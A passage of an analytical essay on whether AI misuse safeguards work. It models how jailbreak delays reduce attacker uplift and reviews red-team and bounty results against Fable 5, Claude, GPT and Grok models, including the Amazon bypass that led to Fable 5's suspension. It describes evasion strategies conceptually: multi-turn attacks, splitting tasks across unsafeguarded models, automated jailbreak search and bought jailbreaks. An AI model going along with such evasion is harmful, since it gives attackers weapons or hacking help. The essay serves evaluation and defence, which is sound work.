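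Without safeguards, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a week needs *r*/*Q* weeks to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) weeks to that time. Suppose an attacker makes 10 requests a week, and getting 100 requests past the safeguards adds 10 weeks. The attacker then needs 20 weeks to make the progress they would have made in 10 weeks without safeguards. The safeguards stretch the success curve over a longer time without lowering its peak, so an attacker with unlimited patience would eventually get all the help the model could give.

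Defences outside AI also fit into these formulas. A vaccine reduces *D*, for example, and DNA screening reduces the chance of success.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that five people a year each spend 20 weeks attempting a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed. With an unsafeguarded model, 8% would succeed after 20 weeks and 3% after 10.

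| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes per year | Extra successes because of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 0.05 | None |
| Unsafeguarded version | 8% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Safeguards that take half the attacker's time to evade | 3% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards that take an hour to evade | Almost 8% | About 0.40 | About 0.35 |

If evasion takes half of the attackers' 20 weeks, expected extra successes fall from 0.35 to 0.10 a year, or from about one every three years to one every ten, even though every attacker gets past the safeguards. If evasion takes only an hour, the safeguards have almost no effect. A test that recorded only whether someone found a jailbreak would give the same result in both cases.

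The average delay can also mislead. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak at once and the other half waste all 20 weeks looking for one. The average loss is still 10 weeks, but the first half succeed 8% of the time and the second half never do, so the overall rate is 4% instead of 3%. Expected extra successes rise to 0.15 a year. The model therefore uses the full range of times the red team took to find a jailbreak.

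The formulas sometimes overstate how much the safeguards help. If evading the safeguards took 19 of the 20 weeks, the formulas could give a chance of success below the 1% that attackers have without AI. A real attacker would probably give up on the model long before then and go back to other methods, or switch to a downloadable model.

In other ways, the model understates the benefit of safeguards because it measures everything in time. It counts a ban as lost hours, but a report to the police could end the attempt. If each of the 10 weeks spent on evasion carried a 5% chance of arrest, the police would catch about 40% of the attackers (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the success rate would fall from 3% to 1.8%. The threat of arrest is much weaker if the developer rarely identifies anyone or the police can't reach them.

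The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a class of harmful requests. This is more than the imaginary novice's budget, so anyone with such a jailbreak would do better to report it than to sell it to the novice. The novice could still pay to search for one, since *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) classes a model's safeguards as strong if finding a reusable universal jailbreak costs more than only $5,000.

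### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The developer in the paper has to defend the claim that its assistant, with safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm. The limit could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. Three claims support the conclusion:

1. The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
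2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Most of the argument supports the second claim. The developer argues that it can reduce the risk within a month of noticing a rise, that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk for the month ahead, and that this estimate is below the limit. The estimate is cautious only if the test requests resemble those of real attackers, the safeguards tested are no stronger than the ones in use, and the testers are better at evasion than novices. The model must also behave in the tests as it does with customers. For several of these points, the only evidence Clymer and colleagues list is expert judgement.

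Writing the argument out this way makes its weak points easier to find. For instance, the first claim would be false if the model also gave substantial help to trained scientists, as Claude Mythos 5 may do. The developer would then need a second safety case for those scientists, with different estimates of their skill, budget and patience.

The third claim is also weaker than it looks. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's own procedures and the argument that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But insiders can remove them by accident. A safety case that covered Anthropic's contractor platforms would have been wrong throughout the eleven-month lapse that The Next Web described, however carefully the company had tested its classifiers. Developers should therefore continually check that their safeguards are running, as well as test whether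 anyone can bypass them.

The AI Security Institute presents this argument as one of several options. A developer could instead try to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society is prepared enough to withstand the misuse.

### How quickly a developer must respond

Safeguards that pass a test before release may fail after it, because far more people are looking for weaknesses. The developer in the paper therefore keeps its red team working after release and feeds the results into the uplift model. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

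To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers start at random times and keep the progress they made before the jailbreak, but afterward they advance as fast as they would without safeguards. In the simulation, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

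The three-month figure depends on example values the researchers chose for the model, and they call the one-month figure an arbitrary stand-in. A real developer can't assume it has three months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a response that took a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

The worked example shows why repairing safeguards quickly matters. Suppose a universal jailbreak is available for 4 of an attacker's 20 weeks. For the other 16 weeks, evasion takes half the attacker's time, so they make 8 weeks' worth of progress, for a total of 12. If the chance of success rises steadily from 3% at 10 weeks to 8% at 20, the attacker's chance is 4%. If the jailbreak stays available for 13 weeks, the chance is a little over 6%. Repairing the safeguards after 4 weeks therefore preserves most of their benefit, even though they failed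 completely during that time.

But the developer's month starts only when it notices the jailbreak, while the three months in the simulation start when the jailbreak appears. The developer therefore has about two months to discover it. Developers may notice a jailbreak posted on a public forum within a day, but one that a small group keeps to itself could go unnoticed for much longer.

Research on repairing safeguards is fairly encouraging. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that defences could adapt to a new kind of jailbreak from a few examples and became better at stopping its variants, but they generally also refused more harmless requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that jailbreaks change fairly slowly, so a detector that developers keep retraining can keep up with them. The researchers added a separate monitor for radically new attacks, but it was less accurate on familiar ones.

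Anthropic has relied on a similar argument for its biological safeguards. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it concentrates on jailbreaks that work reliably for that long. It originally estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. By February 2026, it knew of none that had become public since it introduced the safeguards in May 2025, but the jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

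Safeguards that failed one day in five could still seriously delay an attacker if each question depended on the answer to the last. If those days were evenly spaced, the attacker would wait two days on average for each answer, or 100 days for 50 answers. But an attacker who could prepare all 50 questions in advance would need only one such day. The delay is therefore likely to be greatest for people who need help with experiments that keep going wrong, since they can't know in advance what to ask.

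### When one answer is enough

If an attack depends on a single answer, the attacker has to get past the safeguards only once. By the time the developer fixes the weakness, the attacker already has the answer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave open the problem of threats that develop too quickly for a repair.

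A single harmful answer is a particular concern in hacking. Under Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, one answer can raise a jailbreak's rating. The scale's example is an answer that reveals a serious, hard-to-find and previously unknown flaw in widely used software, which could justify an urgent response even if the jailbreak is unreliable and works for little else.

In biology, experts know less about how many answers an attacker would need. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It thought this less likely to succeed than months of assistance, but said it couldn't be confident. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, and that a single exchange could solve one.

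This objection is convincing for a trained scientist who can do everything else alone. It is weaker for novices, few of whom finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial even with help from models. Anthropic adds that its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, and that in its limited testing many jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on blocking or degrading the first harmful answer rather than on slowing a long project. A developer therefore has good reason to set a wide safety margin and accept more false positives where one answer could do great damage.

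### Jailbreaks that attackers share

A red team measures how long it takes to find a way past the safeguards, but once one person has found a method, others may only have to copy it. If an expert spends 300 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, all five attackers in the worked example could then evade the safeguards in an hour. Expected extra successes would return to about 0.35 a year. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, which is wrong if attackers share methods.

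Clymer and colleagues deal with this by letting the red team use any resource a novice could, including public forums and black markets. When a jailbreak becomes easy to find, the testers should find it too, and the estimated delay should fall. This works well for methods that spread in public, but the testers can miss those shared only among people who trust one another.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that a would-be weapon maker could buy an effective jailbreak, because the seller would have to deal only with people who would not report the jailbreak to collect a bounty, and the buyer would have to risk drawing attention with a suspicious purchase. This reasoning is plausible when the seller deals with strangers, but it is much less reassuring when the buyer is a state, which could outbid the bounty and keep the method secret.

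Automation may be a bigger problem for the argument that safeguards help by making misuse slower and more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its automated red-teaming system took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best results from bounty programmes that had run for weeks to months. Anthropic can probably test its own classifiers more freely than an outsider could, because it doesn't risk being banned. But if attackers obtain similar tools, estimates of the delay based on human testers will be far too high. An attacker could also work on other parts of the plan while the tool searched for a way past the safeguards, so even a search that took weeks might cost them only money.

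### How many people try

Nobody knows how many people attempt attacks of this kind. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes only selected cases and leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't detect, so it can't provide a count.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that an individual or very small group would start an epidemic in a given year. The estimate combines the number of people with various levels of training, the shares of them who could make a virus, would try to and would escape detection, and the chance that the virus would then spread. The baseline is 0.15% a year. It rises to about 1% if AI can teach the laboratory work and help plan the attack, and nobody takes further precautions. But that 1% is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to about 13%.

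An error in the estimated number of attempts affects the estimate of remaining risk much more than the estimate of the share of risk that safeguards remove. In the worked example, the safeguards prevent 0.25 of the 0.35 extra successes, or about 71%. If there were 50 attempts a year instead of 5, all the totals would be ten times as large, but the safeguards would still prevent about 71% of the extra successes. A developer can therefore have good evidence that its safeguards reduce risk without knowing whether the remaining risk is below its limit. In this respect, Premise 4 is easier to defend than a full safety case.

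The number of attempts affects whether the reduction in risk justifies the legitimate work that safeguards block. Righetti valued the increase in risk at about $100 billion a year. If safeguards prevented a tenth of that, the benefit would be $10 billion a year, enough to justify blocking a great many questions. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, the benefit would be $10 million a year, and the lost work of honest biologists could easily outweigh it.

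The worked example also assumes that the number of attempts is the same with and without AI, but a useful model may encourage more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and estimates it separately from the chance that each attack succeeds. Suppose the safeguarded model doubled the number of attempts from 5 to 10. At a 3% success rate, there would be 0.30 expected successes a year, 0.25 more than without AI. If the number of attempts had stayed at 5, the increase would have been 0.10. Safeguards may also discourage some people from trying, so the example could assume too many attempts or too few. In hacking, where one person can use AI to attack many targets, an increase seems more likely.

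Experts expect protective measures to greatly reduce the biological risk from AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if a set of protective measures was also in place. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

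The countermeasures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase, but safeguards wouldn't account for all of that reduction, because the experts were also told to assume that frontier models were closed and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These figures are forecasts about a hypothetical future, so they provide some support for premise 4 but can't replace measurements of real safeguards.

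### Tasks split across several models

The uplift model assumes that attackers send an AI model the same requests whether or not it has safeguards. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) examines attackers who instead give the openly harmful parts of a task to a weaker model without safeguards and ask the stronger model only for help that looks innocent. These attackers may have little or nothing to evade, so *E*(*r*) could be close to zero even if the safeguards are very hard to beat directly. Each developer also receives only part of the evidence, which makes the attacker harder to detect.

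To divide a task, the attacker has to know which parts to separate and how to combine the answers, and a novice may not. The weaker model also has to be capable enough to do its part, which becomes less of an obstacle as open-weight models improve. Anthropic thinks attackers are unlikely to make much progress by asking harmless-looking questions about biology, because it designed its classifiers to limit this tactic.

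A developer can include split tasks in its estimate of the delay by letting the red team use other companies' models, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. The developer also has to reward testers for finding ways to split tasks. Anthropic's biological bounty pays the most for universal jailbreaks, so its testers have less reason to look for a method that never openly breaks the rules.

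## How well safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them

If safeguards work mainly by delaying attackers, as in the uplift model, premise 4 depends on how long the delay is. Testers measure this by attacking the safeguards. Published results range from success in ten minutes to failure after 1,000 hours. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from what the testers attacked and what they counted as success.

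### Five steps for an evaluation

In February 2025 AISI recommended that developers evaluate their safeguards in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards the system will use, including those that control access and those that keep the others working.
3. Gather evidence that they are effective.
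4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down the reasons.

The evidence in the third step can come from red teams, automated attacks, or existing collections of harmful requests. A collection of known attacks is easy to run and repeat, but a developer can train its safeguards to stop every attack in it and still be vulnerable to a new one. Red teams look for new attacks, though their results depend heavily on who is on the team. AISI wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence. It also suggests that developers publish their final justification, with sensitive details removed.

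Without the first step, two people can watch a model answer the same request and disagree about whether a safeguard has failed, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests safeguards by attacking them, in partnership with the leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and still the latest edition as of late November 2026, summarises two years of this work. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered prohibited questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. Anthropic has found that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but developers evidently can't rely on this when the attackers are experts.

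AISI's testers needed more time than before to bypass safeguards. They compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to bypass the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the second system's safeguards required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, additional real-time monitoring, and more work by companies to find and repair universal jailbreaks.

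Seven hours is only one working day, a small delay for an expert with months to spend on an attack. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, but it didn't measure how much longer. If a novice needed ten times as long, the delay would be 70 hours, or less than two working weeks. At 40 times as long, it would be 280 hours, or seven working weeks. The benefit of the safeguards depends greatly on which figure is closer to the truth. AISI also warns that even when a model complies, a novice may not be able to use the answer.

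Two systems aren't enough to establish a trend, and AISI found that progress was very uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, while other models took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were particularly easy to attack.

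AISI found that resistance to attack depended mainly on how much effort a company had put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. Anthropic likewise reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Developers therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

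Expert hours may also be going out of date as a measure. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Testing Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had several outside groups attack its cybersecurity safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives details from the company's system card:

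| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific, simpler task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware written |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
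| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | No answers to single harmful requests |
| AISI | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws |
| AISI, continued | About two days in total | Harmful actions in several steps, but no complete long attack |

10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

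The public bounty was too small to rule out people finding universal jailbreaks after release. Suppose people find them at random, at an average rate of one every *m* hours. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000/*m*), which is 5% when *m* is about 333. The result is therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than 333 hours to find on average, but an average of 500 would be unsurprising. Fable 5 had a potential audience of hundreds of millions. If 1,000 of them each spent an hour a day attacking it, with the same skill as the bounty hunters, they would find about two universal jailbreaks a day at an average of 500 hours each. Most users are less skilled than bounty hunters, and Anthropic could ban persistent attackers, so the actual rate would probably be lower.

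Skill also matters more than the total number of hours. AISI's few testers made more progress towards a universal jailbreak in two days than the bounty hunters did in 1,000 hours. AISI warned against using its times to judge Fable 5's robustness or compare the model with others, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks. The two days therefore can't be compared with the 7 hours in the Trends Report.

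Comparisons between models are more informative when the models face the same test. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever the system blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in its production system.

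0DIN, an outside firm that collects jailbreaks through a bounty programme, found a similar improvement when it tried jailbreaks it already knew about on three Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The unnamed partner's result of zero is consistent with these findings, since that partner used different techniques and tested only requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection.

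Counting jailbreaks also gives trivial successes the same weight as dangerous ones. SecurityWeek reported on a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. When a request to Fable 5 falls back to Opus, it is easy to mistake Opus's output for Fable 5's.

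Etay Maor, a threat researcher at Cato Networks, told SC Media that Fable 5's protections would slow attackers down but were unlikely to stop those with the most time, money and motivation. The test results support this view. It also fits premise 4, which requires only that the delay be long enough to matter.

### Cisco's 88%

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Its headline gave success rates of up to 88%.

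However, the 88% isn't a result for biology. It matches the highest figure in a broader study that Cisco published in May, which covered many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and profanity. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 hosted models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These are some of the success rates:

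| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The study makes a good case against testing models with single prompts alone. GPT-5.4 looked about as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but it failed more than twice as often in longer conversations. Nova 2 Lite did badly on single prompts but best of all the models in conversation. Turning on the setting that lets Grok reason before it answers halved its failures in conversation. A company that builds a product on Grok and turns that setting off to save money could double its exposure to these failures.

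But the study doesn't contradict the results for Fable 5, which wasn't among the 15 models. Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that companies add to finished products, so they mostly measured the effect of training. Fable 5's testers also had to get past classifiers.

Cisco's team also chose many of its prompts because they were good at getting past safeguards. This helps find weaknesses, but the resulting percentages don't measure how often ordinary attackers succeed. Among subjects with at least 50 attacks, success rates ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. Each subject had only about five attacks per model, far too few to judge how well any one model protects biological information.

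The definitions of success differ most. In Cisco's study, an attack succeeded if the model gave one answer that met the attacker's objective, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work across a class of harmful requests. One attack in nine could succeed against a model, as happened with Opus 4.5, without anyone having found a universal jailbreak for it.

A safeguard's measured effectiveness also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, which they describe as feeding a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 6.7% per try would produce that result (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). The same safeguard could therefore be reported as 93% effective against one try or 50% effective against ten.

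It is worrying that five turns were enough to get information about biological weapons, but "information" could mean anything from an encyclopaedia entry to a working protocol. The Next Web's article also contains stronger evidence of a real problem. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked it about poisons and biological weapons. Specialists who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts, but only after the users had received answers. Safeguards also failed by being too strict when Claude blocked scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

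### Fable 5's suspension

The best-known safeguard bypass came from researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the researchers got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one, and Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first.

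Amazon called Trump administration officials on the evening of 11 June, two days after the model's release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said the government had not objected.

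Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", without further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls. The ban on foreign nationals covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

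Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

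Anthropic said that any information the new classifier still let through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but a method is easier to block once the developer has studied it. That rate doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a method nobody has reported.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The government had restricted the model because the earlier version failed. The public knows of the researchers' assessment only from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in reporting it.

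### How serious the bypass was

The government treated the bypass as a threat to national security. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose such a threat because they were no more capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic was overconfident and dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if the company had promptly fixed the problem or paused access.

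Amazon has said very little in public. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. ITPro reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about the capabilities of frontier models in general rather than about Anthropic. Amazon may therefore have seen its finding as an example of a wider problem.

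Anthropic called the method a narrow jailbreak and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the method had only reached into the safety margin. It also said that if governments recalled models over jailbreaks like this one, no company could release a frontier model.

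Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government had badly overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask, and that all AI models need to help with them. Hall, by contrast, thought the headlines about one jailbreak obscured the fact that at least 11 others also worked.

On the published evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris are right that this bypass added very little danger. An attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and found the same flaws without having to bypass any safeguards. But the evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers happened to find. A method that gets an easy flaw past a classifier might, with more work, also get a hard one past it, and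 testing for that takes longer than a day.

Officials who had just heard from Amazon could therefore reasonably have asked for a brief pause while someone checked. Shutting out hundreds of millions of people for 18 days over something older models could do is much harder to justify. The government's complaint about Anthropic's attitude has more merit. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this behaviour, and a company that has promised strong safeguards should investigate a reported failure urgently, even if it expects to find no harm.

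Much of the dispute was about what the safeguards were for. They had failed if they were supposed to stop Fable 5 from finding any vulnerability, but had worked if they were only supposed to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other models couldn't. Anthropic published its detailed list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block only after the model's return, in the same post as its draft scale for jailbreaks. If Anthropic had publicly followed AISI's first step before the launch, Amazon and the government would have had something definite to test against.

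### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Computer security already has a standard for rating ordinary software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The evaluator scores a jailbreak on the four criteria that Anthropic proposed in June and adds up the scores. Applied to the published facts about Amazon's finding, the criteria give roughly these results:

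| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Fairly low: several vulnerabilities but only one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Unclear: the prompting seems simple, but the model did not carry out an attack |
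| Discoverability | It is public or easy to find | Probably high, if a defender's ordinary questions were enough |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. This is sensible because even a widely known jailbreak does no damage if it unlocks nothing new. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would have received this rating, the lowest on the scale. Arguing for a higher rating would require showing that the method gave attackers something they couldn't get from other models.

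Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Similarly, a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's ability to attack company networks would score lower now than in June, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scale has the same weakness as every measure of marginal risk, because a developer can rate its own jailbreaks as minor by pointing to other companies' poorly protected models.

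The draft's treatment of discoverability is also questionable. A jailbreak scores zero on this criterion if finding it takes months of specialist work. Petty criminals are unlikely to do that work, but a state could, and it would keep the result secret. The draft lets evaluators raise the final level, but never lower it, if the scores understate the danger. The scores might understate it if the developer cannot fix the weakness quickly, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others that have not been fixed. Evaluators should probably use this discretion whenever a state is a plausible attacker.

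In June, the government described a national security threat, while Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak. A common scale would have helped even if nobody agreed with every score. The two sides could have argued about whether weaker models could do the same, and tested those models to find out.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft, but the company had begun to use the scale's terms. The September system card for Fable 5.1 states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the five levels, so the statement would be true even if testers had found a high-severity jailbreak.

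### Making results comparable

A severity scale helps people judge one jailbreak, but customers and governments also need to compare whole systems. At present one company may publish bounty hours, another a success rate and a third nothing. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for improving this:

1. Companies should test safeguards on shared benchmarks, and report the results for each type of biological risk along with the rate of false positives.
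2. They should report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how capable the model is once someone has.
3. They should report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the safeguards may differ.
4. They should specify how safeguards will get stronger as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even before it reaches the next capability threshold.
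5. They should explain how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings.
6. They should give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more useful to science.
7. They should add other oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions.

The first recommendation would stop a company from advertising a high block rate without disclosing that it also blocks half of all harmless questions. The second would make AISI's 7-hour figure much more meaningful, because readers could compare it with the same measurement for other models. The third might have exposed the eleven-month lapse on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because someone would have had to check each platform to report on it separately.

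GovAI also proposes combining the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a system's defences are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. This would be convenient for officials, who can't read every system card. But attackers look for the weakest point, so a level should depend more on the worst result than on the average, which could hide a serious gap. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and largely neglect access controls and monitoring after release, so nobody can yet calculate such a level reliably.

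Companies may learn to pass shared benchmarks without making their models safer. Conley and Chang cite research finding that many safety benchmarks track a model's general ability, so scores could rise simply because models had become more capable. They want companies to publish success rates for each type of attack with every release, and to review any model whose results on single prompts and longer conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models they tested would have needed such a review. Companies should publish these figures alongside the results of a new attack by outsiders such as AISI, because they can't prepare for that attack as they can for a published benchmark.

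## Laws, company commitments and government pressure

A developer that doubts the case for safeguards might still build them because it has promised to, the law requires it, or a government wants them. In 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and by the end of 2025 twelve had done so. Several laws now refer to these frameworks. Most of this pressure gives developers more reason to announce safeguards than to prove that they work.

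### Promises tied to capabilities

Most frameworks have two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The table's entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the versions of the companies' frameworks in force in 2025.

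| Company | Threshold | Safeguards that follow | If the safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence | A promised delay only in certain competitive situations |
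| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Resistance to jailbreaks, usage monitoring and access for vetted users, through a list of "potential safeguards" | A promise to halt further development at critical thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level", at which the risk of severe harm is heightened | Measures that the company "may include" | No clear, binding promise to stop |

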